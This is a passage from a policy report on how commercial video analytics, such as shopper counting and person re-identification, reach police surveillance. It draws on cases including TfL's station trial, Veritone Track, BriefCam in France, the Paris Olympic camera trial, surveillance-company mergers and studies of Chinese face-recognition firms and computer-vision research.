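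Supervisors marked only 1% of alerts as wrong, but this is not an error rate, because staff used the system voluntarily and responded to just over 60% of the alerts sent to them. The software closed any alert left unanswered for an hour. One per cent of 19,000 alerts is 190, fewer than the 644 alerts for bikes and scooters, many of which TfL says were false. The figure also excludes incidents that the cameras missed. TfL found missed fare evaders by watching hours of recordings, then used them to improve the model.

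To test the weapons detector, a firearms officer from the British Transport Police, which covers the railways, carried a machete and a handgun around the closed station. But transport staff ran the system, and TfL is not a police body, so the trial falls outside state surveillance as defined here.

At the start of the trial, TfL promised to blur every face and delete images after 14 days. When it extended the trial after six months, it unblurred the faces of suspected fare evaders and asked for tools to link one person's offences and keep those images for longer. Under the plan, revenue inspectors would link the offences by eye, using the pictures and reports from station staff. They would study when a repeat offender usually travelled, wait at the station, and pass the evidence to prosecutors. They could also ask the British Transport Police for information. Too few reports came in to build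 a single case before the trial ended.

TfL did all this with the same old analogue cameras. Once a system picks out individuals and stores their pictures, identifying them is largely a decision about settings and staff procedures. TfL carried out a data protection assessment before the trial and updated it for the change. The updated assessment allowed the change.

TfL's later work has been narrower. BBC News' *TfL aims to use more AI to improve platform safety* describes software at Custom House station that looks for objects on the tracks. By August 2026, the British Transport Police had announced that it would extend its trial of live facial recognition, which does not use posture, to Underground stations (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*).

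## How did shop and traffic analytics reach the police?

Shop and traffic analytics can reach the police easily because the software barely has to change. Counting visitors, measuring queues and tracing paths through a shop's aisles takes the same detection, tracking and re-identification as following a suspect. There is good evidence that police in France and the United States have bought or used such software. The evidence that any of it was first made for shops or roads is much weaker, and one of the best-known products was meant for police work from the beginning.

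### Counting shoppers and spotting intruders

A common way to count shoppers is to draw a line across the doorway in the camera's picture and check which side of it each tracked person is on. If the line runs from $A$ to $B$ and the person is at $P$, the software computes

$$c=(x_B-x_A)(y_P-y_A)-(y_B-y_A)(x_P-x_A)$$

and the sign of $c$ gives the side. Suppose the doorway runs from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and the woman in the green coat moves from (2, −1) to (2, 1). The value of $c$ changes from −4 to 4, so the shop adds one visitor. When she leaves, it changes from 4 to −4 and the shop subtracts one. A station that wants to catch people walking in through an exit can run the same calculation and raise an alarm for one of the two changes.

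Queue monitoring works in much the same way. The shop marks an area of floor by the tills, counts the people in it, and calls another cashier when there are more than, say, six. Dividing the count by the size of the area gives crowd density. In an area where nobody should be, the system raises an alarm when it counts one person. These measurements don't require identifying anyone, and they work for cars as well as people.

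A French trial of crowd software in 2024 showed the overlap between safety and commercial uses. According to the official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), density alerts could also lead railway and metro operators to broken ticket machines or obstacles in passengers' way. A shop manager would want the same alert. But the committee pointed out that these were operating problems, and the law allowed the software only for safety.

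Following one person also takes re-ID. A shop that measures how long each customer stays may already have this, along with a gallery of customers listed by number. An investigator needs the gallery's individual entries, with their pictures, places and times, rather than just the totals the shop needs. Whether the system can serve an investigator depends mostly on how long the operator keeps the gallery and who may search it.

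### Veritone Track

Veritone's Track tool finds people by build, hair and clothing. It can also assemble a timeline of one person's movements across different places and video feeds. Veritone demonstrated it to MIT Technology Review on footage ranging from subway stations to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Veritone, whose customers are mostly in media, has moved towards policing, but its Track tool had a police purpose from the start. Ryan Steelberg, the chief executive, said the "whole vision behind Track in the first place" was how to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". The parent business contributed a customer base and an existing suite of AI tools, and police can get Track through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

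Restrictions on face recognition gave Veritone a market for Track. Montana and Maine sharply limit when police may use face recognition, and San Francisco and Oakland ban it almost completely. Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025) reports that at least a dozen states have limits and that there are no federal rules. Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale* reports Veritone's claim that Track uses no biometrics, although lawyers disagree about what counts as biometrics. The Marshall Project lists Track among the ways police can get round face recognition rules, which Veritone has said was its aim. It is unclear whether any force uses Track in a place that bans face recognition.

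Track uses skin tone to tell people apart, according to a company spokesperson, but does not let users search by it. The restriction therefore applies only to the search menu, and Veritone could remove it without retraining the model. In October 2024 Veritone added vehicles to the tool, so users may be able to keep tracking a suspect who gets into a car. In May 2025 Track still worked only on recorded video, but Steelberg claimed that a live version was less than a year away.

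Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, defended Track as a "culling tool" that helps investigators find the important parts of a video, and denied that it was for general surveillance. Steelberg hoped that it would exonerate people as well as catch them. He also weakened Gacek's defence by calling it "our Jason Bourne app", after the fictional spy hunted by his own agency.

The ACLU, which learned of Track from MIT Technology Review, said it was the first tracking system of its kind it had seen in wide use in the United States. The ACLU's Jay Stanley accepted that Track would help police solve some crimes but called it "a potentially authoritarian technology". He was especially worried about federal agencies using it as the government stepped up its monitoring of immigrants and protesters. His colleague Nathan Wessler argued that police might now search videos they had previously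 ignored because no face was visible. He said Track gave officers an ability they had never had, as well as speeding up their work.

Wessler's last point goes too far, since detectives have long followed suspects from one camera to the next by hand. But that takes so many hours that they tend to do it only for serious crimes, and software removes much of that limit. The timeline function also weakens Gacek's defence, because an officer who only wants to skip empty footage doesn't need one person's path across several cameras.

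### BriefCam and the French police

Track's police customers are known mostly through Veritone. In France, a government ministry and a regulator have both confirmed police use of a similar product from BriefCam, an Israeli company bought by the camera maker Canon. In *Logiciel Briefcam*, a written question to the interior minister, member of parliament Aurélien Saintoul wrote that the software can detect, track, extract, classify and catalogue a person in surveillance video, and that the company also offers face recognition.

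On 14 November 2023 the investigative news organisation Disclose reported that the national police had used BriefCam illegally and in secret since 2015. Disclose alleged that officers actively used the face recognition without oversight or a judicial request, according to Cornet and Baudry's summary of the article for two government inspectorates in *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (2024).

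The French data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered an inspection the next day. CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) records that its staff examined the interior ministry's documents and visited two services, the judicial police of the Paris police prefecture and the gendarmerie's criminal intelligence service. (The gendarmerie is a second national police force, with military status.)

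The ministry said in its defence, in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the software ran only on a dedicated computer with no connection to any database. For that reason, it said, investigators had not at first treated it as software regulated by a 2012 decree. The national police filed a compliance statement with the CNIL on 14 December 2023, a month after the article, and the gendarmerie suspended its use of the software. Keeping the software offline limits the harm, because it can't check a face against a national file, but an officer can still load several cameras' recordings and follow one person through them.

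The CNIL's findings supported only part of Disclose's account. CNIL (2024) found that the police and gendarmerie did not run this kind of analysis on live video. They may run it on recordings in a criminal investigation if they follow the code of criminal procedure and declare the software to the CNIL, which gave the ministry formal notice to comply. Thiérache (2025), in *French governmental bodies are under scrutiny by the Data Protection Authority*, also notes that inspectors saw no live use in public places.

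The Connexion's *French councils ‘broke rules’ on smart camera surveillance of public* reports that six communes also received formal notices and that the illegal activity included real-time face recognition. If real-time face recognition was used, it must have been in the communes, since the CNIL found no live use by the national forces.

BriefCam is a grade 4 case because the ministry accepts that its services had the software. This is strong evidence of police use, but the French findings cover only what the police did with the software. They don't show that BriefCam developed it for shops or sold it to them first, so they are no evidence of a transfer from retail to policing.

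### The Olympic camera trial

In May 2023, six months before the BriefCam story, the French parliament allowed a trial of live video analysis at large sports, leisure and cultural events, as part of the preparations for the 2024 Paris Olympics. According to the evaluation committee, software makers had already sold such systems to companies and public bodies, although their legal status was unclear. Operators also wanted help monitoring their cameras. SNCF, the national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

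The government asked suppliers for software that could detect people or vehicles in closed areas, crowd movements and abnormal crowd density. Detecting abandoned objects, weapons, fires and people on the ground was optional. A national testing laboratory tried five competing products on footage that the interior ministry had made for the tests. Technical quality counted for 60% of the score and price for 40%. Wintics, a French company, came first for the Paris region and for transport. Videtics won the region that includes Cannes. A third company, Chapvision, won another area, but nobody ran a trial there.

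The software did less than Track or BriefCam. It could not identify or categorise people, and its alerts gave only the camera, the time and the kind of event, without marking the part of the picture that had triggered them. An officer could still follow the person manually on other cameras, which French law already allowed.

The suppliers had trained their models before the trial. The committee noted that footage from the trial could have improved them, but the French law didn't permit its collection. The law therefore prevented the trial from producing a dataset like the one made from footage at Duke.

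By the end of 2024 the trial had covered about 30 events, 70 places and 800 cameras, and cost roughly €886,000. SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP, the Paris police and the town of Cannes took part. The table shows the main counts. "Olympics" and "Paralympics" mean the 2024 Games, and SNCF's figures cover six events.

| Event | Operator | Alerts | False alerts | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
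| Someone in a closed area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | A passenger on the platform seems to be over the track |
| Someone in a closed area | SNCF | 893 | 233 | People getting on and off trains |
| High crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | People hidden behind others |
| High crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | Cameras too high to separate people |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | At the Cannes marathon, the software had the direction reversed |
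| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | A group walking the same way without hurrying |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | Benches, bins, puddles |
| Abandoned object | SNCF | 629 | 423 | Station furniture, reflections |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | Car headlights, illuminated signs |

The software did best at the tasks closest to ordinary counting. About one in eight of RATP's density alerts was false, compared with more than three in four of its alerts for abandoned objects. To detect an abandoned bag, the software must determine that nobody nearby owns it, and it often failed when the owner sat down or wore colours similar to the wall. It also regularly mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.

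Detection of fallen people was very poor, and at Cannes the software once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. Only Cannes tried to detect firearms, using Videtics' software, because Wintics didn't think its own was good enough. At the film festival, an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose could set off an alarm, while the software missed some guns carried by police officers. By the Christmas market, with better-placed cameras, it detected soldiers' weapons. The only alert that sent officers to check was for a blunt Japanese sword that someone had won at a fairground stall.

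The share of false alerts leaves out the real events that the software missed, which the committee had little way of counting. Operators had also set some thresholds high to limit the number of alerts. A density alert often required more than ten people at over five per square metre. RATP set its threshold for crowd movement so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics.

Even correct alerts were often useless. Of the 102 unattended objects that SNCF's software correctly detected during the Olympics, 81 were cleaning equipment. RATP passed only 14 of 1,569 correct alerts to its control room. The committee counted one police intervention that depended on the software, when someone entered a closed area at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue. SNCF intervened four times during the Games and three times at earlier events. At the Cannes film festival, the software raised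 37,194 alarms, of which staff dealt with 25,639, and none required anyone to go and look.

These low numbers don't prove that the software would be useless elsewhere. Police, gendarmes and volunteers crowded the Olympic sites, so somebody had usually seen the problem already. The committee found the clearest benefit on a large area of riverbank with few patrols, and described the overall operational value as limited but real. According to Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, members of parliament and the committee agreed that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games. The Sénat, the upper house, judged the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It leaned towards extending the trial, partly because everyone who had used the software liked it.

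The Paris and Cannes police used the software on real crowds, so the trial is grade 4 evidence for state use. SNCF's and RATP's own use, like TfL's at Willesden Green, falls outside this report's definition of state surveillance. The events on the list resemble those a traffic engineer or a shop would measure, but that does not establish where Wintics or Videtics got their software.

### From a temporary trial to 2030

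The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. The government's allies in parliament tried to extend it through a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on procedural grounds in April 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that campaigns against the software, the council found that the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill. A later law on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived the trial until the end of 2027.

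In 2026 a security law known as RIPOST extended the authorisation again. The text that both houses negotiated, in Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026), allows the analysis until 31 December 2030, only to prevent terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, mostly Green members, had tried to keep the 2027 end date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

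According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the new rules also let police run the software outside events, around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to such risks. An authorisation can last three months, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. In September 2026 the interior ministry had not yet published its list of eligible places. La Quadrature du Net expects the authorities to interpret the rules loosely, since they had already used the trial for Taylor Swift concerts and football matches. It also fears that use could become near-permanent, which the renewal rule it describes would not prevent.

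The software is likely to become more capable over the same period. The evaluation committee expected the next products to combine language models with vision-language models, perform very well and be hard to regulate. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, October 2026) reported that Toulouse had tried out a controversial program. Asked whether it could spot a wanted person live on a public street from a photograph, one person said "we are ready" as far as the technology goes, if the law ever allowed it in an extreme case such as terrorism.

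French shops have had less success than the police in getting legal cover for video analysis. Some supermarkets use software, such as Veesion's, that analyses customers' movements for signs of theft. La Quadrature du Net writes that both the CNIL and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, have found such software illegal, and that shops keep installing it. A bill in the Assemblée nationale would have allowed a trial in shops and shopping centres until the end of 2027, solely to prevent theft. Paul Midy, who had proposed the bill, tried to add its contents to RIPOST, but negotiators from the two houses dropped his amendment. Parliament therefore authorised live video analysis for the police before it did so for shops, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the technology became normal in shops first and then spread to the state.

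### Published code and shared footage

Retailers can also pass on their technology by releasing it as open-source code. JD.com's research arm did this with FastReID, which was used to group footage of supermarket shoppers by person for the Gait3D dataset. This task closely resembled a police search because the footage came from ordinary cameras and the shoppers had not been enrolled in advance.

An investigator with recordings from several street cameras could use the same code for the same purpose. The supermarket project is evidence that the code works on real footage, at least when people check its output, but not that any police force or police supplier has used it. As with OpenPose, such use would leave few traces.

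Police can use a shop's footage even if the shop analyses nothing, so footage is often simpler to pass on than software. According to an Assemblée nationale report on the shop bill, French investigators can run analysis software on recordings from existing cameras to answer a judicial request. The bill places cameras in shops and shopping centres under the same legal heading as public ones. A supermarket that may not legally analyse its customers' movements can therefore give the police a recording that they may analyse.

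Some police forces have a standing connection to civil cameras instead of asking for recordings. During the Olympic trial, the Paris police linked their system to the cameras of Viparis, the company that runs the exhibition centre at Porte de Versailles, and ran Wintics' software on them. The police didn't have to install their own cameras and could see inside the building, whereas at other sites they mostly saw only the surroundings. RATP's live video goes to its own control rooms and to a security coordination centre at the Paris police prefecture. Neither company is a shop, but these links are direct evidence of civil cameras feeding police analysis.

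French police are also gaining wider access to vehicle data. RIPOST makes it easier for them to use number-plate readers in towns and car parks, according to La Quadrature du Net, and lets them keep the data for a year. The negotiated text also provides for agreements that give the police, gendarmerie and customs access to number-plate data collected by private organisations.

It also sets up a three-year trial in which software looks for vehicle movements that may reveal organised crime or car theft. Only intelligence staff may use the software, on up to four months of data, and an alert can't by itself justify a decision against anyone. The software may not use photographs of the people in the cars. The government will not publish the decree that sets the search criteria, so outsiders will find it hard to tell which journeys the software treats as suspicious.

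## What did company mergers change?

Mergers mostly made existing surveillance tools easier to sell and to connect to civilian cameras. They rarely gave police a capability that nobody had offered them before. In one of the larger deals, a car park operator bought a face recognition company, which moved the technology from surveillance to civilian use.

If a firm that supplies police forces buys a small company whose software counts customers for a pharmacy chain, the firm's sales staff can offer that software to every force they deal with. The pharmacies' cameras may also gain functions. Much video analysis runs on a server that receives the pictures, so the owner can add person search by installing a program there, without changing the cameras. If the firm also sells police a system that takes in outside video, the pharmacies can let officers watch their cameras through it.

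Two companies can get the same results through a partnership, without merging. A purchase can also leave both products much as they were.

### Seven purchases

| Date | Buyer and company bought | Civilian market | Police or public customers | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Canon, Milestone | Shops, factories, airports, traffic | Police forces | Stayed a separate company, later absorbed BriefCam |
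| 2015 | Canon, Axis | Traffic and business analytics | City surveillance | In 2018 its add-on for Milestone still needed manual installation |
| 2018 | Canon, BriefCam | Traffic and business analytics | Police forces | Stayed open to other makers' equipment, merged with Milestone in 2024 |
| 2021 | Irisity, Agent Vi | Airports, power stations, campuses | "Smart city" projects | Combined with Irisity's own analytics |
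| February 2024 | Axon, Fusus | Schools, shops | Police forces | Joined Axon's body cameras, drones and number-plate reader |
| Early 2024 | Irisity, Ultinous | Safety and business analytics | None named | Became Irisity's development centre in Budapest |
| January 2025 | Metropolis, Oosto | Casinos, hospitals, schools | Public transport systems | Moved into a parking business |

Canon, the Japanese camera maker, assembled the widest range of video surveillance companies. Axis makes the cameras, and the Danish company Milestone makes video management software, which records and displays the pictures from a building's cameras. BriefCam analyses the recordings. SecurityInfoWatch's *Canon grows its video surveillance portfolio with BriefCam acquisition* dates BriefCam's main feature, which condenses hours of video for quick searching, to 2007.

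The Canon purchases are weak evidence that a change of owner leads to police use. If the press account is right, French police had already been using BriefCam for three years when Canon bought it. Canon also kept the companies separate for a long time. ITS International (2018) reported that BriefCam would keep working with other companies' products, and Milestone made a similar promise when Canon bought it. A May 2018 entry in IPVM's *Canon Overview* notes that customers still had to download and install an Axis plug-in for Milestone themselves, although Canon owned both.

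Milestone Systems and BriefCam merged in 2024, six years after Canon bought BriefCam. Milestone sells an add-on called XProtect Rapid REVIEW, which brings BriefCam's technology to Milestone's own video management software. That software has more than 500,000 installations, though only some of them will have the add-on. With it, a shop or police force that already uses the software can search its recordings in a new way without replacing any cameras.

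Companies can also sell privacy tools through the same sales channel. In April 2025 Milestone bought brighter AI, a 24-person company, for its anonymisation technology, according to Milestone Systems' *Milestone acquires brighter AI adding state-of-the art anonymization technology to company line-up*.

Irisity seems to have bought companies mainly to expand its sales territory. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists immediate expansion into new regions as the first benefit of buying Ultinous. Agent Vi, which Irisity had bought three years earlier for $67.5 million, already had thousands of installations in more than 90 countries. Trend's *Irisity buys Israeli video analytics co Agent Vi* explains that whoever operates Agent Vi's system decides what counts as suspicious behaviour, and the software sends an alert when it happens. A campus and a police force could therefore set up the same product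 to look for quite different things.

### Axon and the cameras in shops and schools

Axon's purchase of Fusus is the clearest case of private footage becoming available to the police. Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras, and Fusus makes software for real-time crime centres, where police watch live video and other data from across a city. Vice's *Bodycam Maker Axon Is on a Mission to Surveil America with AI* reported that Fusus lets police tap into camera networks in schools, shops and elsewhere, and apply AI to the footage.

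Fusus already connected police to private cameras before Axon bought it. According to Police Magazine's *Axon Acquires Real-Time Crime Center Tech Company Fusus* (2024), the two companies had been partners since May 2022. Axon was also an investor in Fusus, according to the trade magazine SDM. The purchase brought the connection to private cameras inside a company that police forces already bought from. According to the announcement, the deal would also help Axon grow in retail, healthcare and private security.

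On the day of the purchase, Axon argued for connecting such places in *Protect life in real time* (2024), which opens with a shooting at an Atlanta hospital in May 2023. The argument is reasonable, because officers on their way to a gunman would be safer and faster if they could see inside the building. But the connection also exists on ordinary days, when what officers can see depends on the terms the hospital sets. Patients in the waiting room are unlikely to know those terms.

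By February 2026 Fusus combined fixed cameras, body cameras and drones in one display. Charley Moore, an Axon product manager, presented it with Lightpost, the company's new plate reader, which is powered by streetlights. Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026) summarises the talk, including a hit-and-run case that a trial of the two products helped to resolve in 20 minutes. The example comes from the company and involves a vehicle, so it is weak evidence of how often police look through a shop's cameras. On the public record described here, Fusus is a grade 3 case. Its software was for public safety work from the start, and only the footage comes from civilian sources.

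### A face recognition company goes into parking

Oosto, formerly AnyVision, is an Israeli company that sells live face recognition. It had raised $352 million from investors, but Metropolis, an American parking company, bought it for $125 million in shares. Biometric Update's *Oosto bought for $125M, far less than $352M raised* attributes the low price partly to earlier controversies over surveillance and partly to Oosto's failure to commercialise its technology.

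Metropolis uses cameras to recognise cars, so drivers can leave a car park without stopping to pay. When it bought Oosto, it had more than 4,000 sites and 50 million customers, according to Oosto (2025). Within a year it had expanded to petrol stations and fast-food restaurants. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Alex Israel, now pitches a "recognition economy" in which cameras in garages, hotels and shops identify people as they arrive.

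This deal brought a security product into everyday commerce, and the announcement names no police customer. It still matters for surveillance because it could make it easier to link movements to a name. A shop that tracks a visitor only as "number 17" needs an outside record to identify them. A parking company that takes payment already has an account for the driver, and if it adds the driver's face, it can recognise the same person on foot. Police with a court order could then ask for a named customer's movements rather than for hours of video, though there is no documented case of this.

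### Adding face recognition to Flock's cameras without a merger

Garrett Langley, chief executive of the number-plate camera company Flock, said in a video, "We will not add facial recognition to our devices." In May 2026 a salesperson from another company, VIDIZMO, emailed the deputy police chief of Johnson City, Tennessee, offering a way round this. Koebler (2026), in *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition*, reports that the salesperson promised to put Flock data and Axon body camera footage in one place, where investigators could search all of it by face, vehicle or object.

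VIDIZMO, a video analysis company several decades old, had started offering face recognition to police only in the previous six months. Its software can run on live video as well as recordings.

There are two ways to connect it to Flock, according to VIDIZMO's *Flock Safety (FlockOS)*:

- *Importing records.* The software copies Flock's plate readings and clips into VIDIZMO's library, where investigators can search them later.
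- *Reading cameras live.* VIDIZMO's software analyses the video as it arrives. This works only with cameras that publish a stream it can reach, and the company would have to check which ones do.

Neither connection exists yet. VIDIZMO describes the connector as "not prebuilt", and its chief executive, Nadeem Khan, told Koebler that the company had not run face recognition on Flock footage, though it "would love to do the integration". The Johnson City police said they never took a call with the company, so the offer is at most grade 1 evidence.

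The plan shows the limits of a supplier's refusal. Langley's promise is about Flock's devices, but Khan pointed out that an agency can import clips it has exported under its own authorised access. Flock had no part in the plan and, Khan said, did not know of it. Flock could make live access harder by closing its streams, but it would struggle to stop exports because police need the clips as evidence.

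Flock Safety has also added functions itself by software update. It says it added its alerts about people because agencies wanted them. In *Camera Integrations*, Flock offers to turn a customer's ordinary video camera into a plate reader. A shop that bought a camera to watch its car park could have a plate reader the next day, with the same camera and the same owner.

### Police contracts and commercial products in China

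Civilian and police work can end up in the same company through a merger or because one company serves both markets. Economists have measured the effects of serving both, and their evidence suggests that police work helps firms build civilian products, whereas people usually worry that civilian work will help firms build police tools.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms, including Megvii and Hikvision, which both used the Duke footage. They matched the firms to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to the official register of new software. They then used a machine learning model to sort the software into products for government, products for commercial customers and general products.

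A firm that analyses video for a police department probably gets to train on it. Beraja and colleagues could not see the data change hands, so they used the number of cameras as a stand-in. They called a contract "data-rich" if the police agency was in a prefecture (a Chinese administrative area) with more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They then estimated

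$$y_{it}=\sum_T \beta_{1T}\,T_{it}\,\text{Data}_i+\sum_T \beta_{2T}\,T_{it}+\alpha_t+\gamma_i+\varepsilon_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is the number of commercial products that firm $i$ had released by half-year $t$. $T_{it}$ marks how long before or after the firm's first police contract that half-year was, and $\text{Data}_i$ is 1 if the contract was data-rich and 0 if not. The term $\alpha_t$ accounts for whatever affected the whole industry in that half-year, $\gamma_i$ accounts for the firm's characteristics that don't change over time, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining error. So $\beta_{2T}$ measures the change after a data-scarce contract, and $\beta_{1T}$ measures the additional change after a data-rich one.

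Three years after the contract, firms with data-scarce contracts had gained about 5.8 commercial products beyond the industry trend ($\beta_{2T}$). Firms with data-rich contracts had gained about 7.7. The difference of 1.9 ($\beta_{1T}$) equals 20.2% of the level before the contract. Firms with data-rich contracts also gained an extra 2.9 government products, or 51.9%.

The estimate is fairly imprecise. Its standard error implies a range of about 0.8 to 2.9 extra commercial products. At 18 months the estimated effect was 0.5, and the true effect could have been zero.

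The firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital than the others, which raises the concern that better firms win better contracts. But before the contract, they were not releasing software any faster, once the model allowed for fixed differences between firms. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most, and when they looked only at firms whose first contract was outside their home province.

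The study's measurement of products is a bigger weakness. The sorting model identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time, and a count of products does not measure their quality or sales. Beraja and colleagues' example of a firm that trains on police video and then sells customer-tracking software to shops is hypothetical. The study covers face recognition, so it can only suggest what happens with re-ID or gait recognition.

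A later study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), found that local police in China bought more face recognition after episodes of unrest. Weather that normally encourages protest led to less of it in places that had already bought more of the technology. The study treated a police contract as politically motivated if the area had seen above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after a first contract of this kind, firms had produced about 10 more software products, a rise of 48.6%, and were three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the additional products were for commercial customers.

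The 48.6% can't be compared with the 20.2% in the earlier study because it measures the whole change after a contract and covers all software, while the 20.2% measures only the extra commercial output from having more cameras behind the contract.

Exports also take the technology to other governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. It found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of unrest. Mature democracies made more deals on average than these countries, 18.2 against 8.5, but fewer with China. The list comes largely from announcements and news reports and includes sales to private companies, so it doesn't count police purchases alone.

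These studies explain why common ownership could matter even when a merger adds no new product. After one business buys another, the combined firm can put a model trained on police video into a shop's software without an outside sale or licence. We can't tell from the Chinese data whether Canon or Axon has done this.

### Could police have bought the same thing elsewhere?

There is a good case that mergers add little, because police have plenty of suppliers. An industry analyst quoted on BriefCam's website counted about 120 video analytics companies in 2018, and in 2021 IPVM published a directory of more than 100 companies selling face recognition for video surveillance. Police can also often get two systems connected through a partnership between suppliers. Fusus was working with Axon 21 months before Axon bought it, and Coreforce (2026) announced in January that police using its crime centre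 software would be able to see Flock's alerts and search its plate data there.

Buyers have less choice than the number of suppliers suggests. IPVM's *Avigilon Alta H6SL Cloud Camera Tested* notes that virtually every company that entered the market in the 1990s and 2000s, except Genetec, has since been bought. Motorola Solutions, which IPVM ranks with Canon as the two biggest makers of video surveillance equipment outside China, bought Envysion in November 2021. Still, mergers do not necessarily reduce the functions available, and a police force that dislikes one owner's product can usually find another.

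The objection is weaker for footage. Many companies can sell a police force software to search a hospital's video, but none can supply the video unless the hospital agrees. A company that sells to both has a reason to ask the hospital, and the hospital is more likely to connect its cameras if it already buys equipment from that company. If acquisitions have had an effect of their own, it is probably on police access to footage. Measuring that effect for Axon would require knowing how many shops, schools and hospitals connected their cameras to Fusus before and after February 2024, and how quickly rival systems that kept the same owners grew over the same periods.

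## How often does vision research end up in surveillance?

Nobody has measured how often computer vision research ends up in state surveillance. The two best-known studies measured earlier stages. One found that about 5.5% of computer vision papers deal with surveillance tasks. The other found that 90% of sampled papers from a leading conference extracted data about people. Both figures can be right, because a paper about one task can contribute to inventions that perform another.

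### Sorting papers by task

The lower figure comes from Acharya and colleagues, whose six surveillance tasks appeared in the first section. They used one language model to identify the computer vision papers in a collection of more than 100 million publications, and another to extract the names of research tasks from titles and abstracts. They then counted the papers that matched their list of 39 terms for the six tasks, such as "person re-identification" and "crowd density".

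They counted about 14,000 such papers out of roughly 260,000 from 2015 to 2019. The share stayed fairly stable while both totals grew. The number of re-ID papers grew much faster than the field, from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 56% of the re-ID papers over the five years, and nearly two-thirds of those from 2019.

The trade news site ID Tech Wire took this to mean that China is disproportionately invested in surveillance technology. The figures support that for re-ID, crowd counting and the detection of attempts to fool face recognition, but not for surveillance research as a whole. Surveillance research made up 6% of China's computer vision papers in 2019, compared with 4% in the United States and the European Union, and between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China leads in most of these tasks largely because it publishes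 more than a third of all computer vision papers.

The 5.5% figure depends on the list of terms, which is too wide in some places and too narrow in others. The list includes face detection, which ordinary cameras use to focus, but leaves out gait recognition, so a paper about recognising people by their walk counts only if its title or abstract also names a listed task. Acharya and colleagues found that adding general terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety" would still have left the share below 7%.

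They also covered only papers in English. They cite another CSET study that found 470 computer vision publications from 2010 to 2019 by China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. Chinese security forces publish their AI research mostly in Chinese, so the 5.5% figure probably leaves out most of what police researchers in China wrote.

### Following papers into patents

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published the higher figure in *Nature* in 2025. They studied more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's three main conferences, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. According to the publisher's press release, posted on Scimex as *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s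 to the 2010s. The technologies include face recognition, detection of people as they shop or gather in groups, and analysis of homes, streets and offices.

The 90% comes from a smaller exercise in which the team read random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents. They found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data relating to humans. Samples of that size have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap between these figures and 5.5%. The definition explains much more of the gap, because it includes patents for cars that brake for pedestrians and for measuring a patient's stride.

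The number of papers linked to surveillance rose fivefold, but the conference also grew. *Position* (2026), a paper about how vision researchers use the word "unsupervised", counts 17,435 CVPR papers from 2015 to 2025, nearly as many in eleven years as Kalluri and colleagues studied over three decades. Patent applicants therefore had many more recent papers to cite, so the number linked to surveillance could have risen fivefold without any rise in their share. However, papers from the late 2010s had had little time to collect patent citations, which biases the count in the other direction.

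A patent also doesn't show that a technology is in use, and many patents never become products. An applicant may cite a paper because the invention builds on it, or only to list earlier work in the area. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) describes most of the patents as ones that "can be used" in surveillance technologies, which refers only to possible use. Scimex's headline was that most computer vision research is "for spying on people", but the study did not measure the purpose of the research.

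### How both counts can be right

The table shows how some typical papers would probably fare under each definition.

| What the paper is about | Part of the 5.5%? | Extracts data about people? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pedestrians between cameras | Yes | Yes |
| Estimating the poses of several people at once | No, unless it names a listed task | Yes |
| Detecting everyday objects, people included | No, unless it names a listed task | Yes |
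| Mapping the rooms of a home | No | Probably, since homes are human spaces |
| Removing noise from photographs | No | Depends on the photographs |

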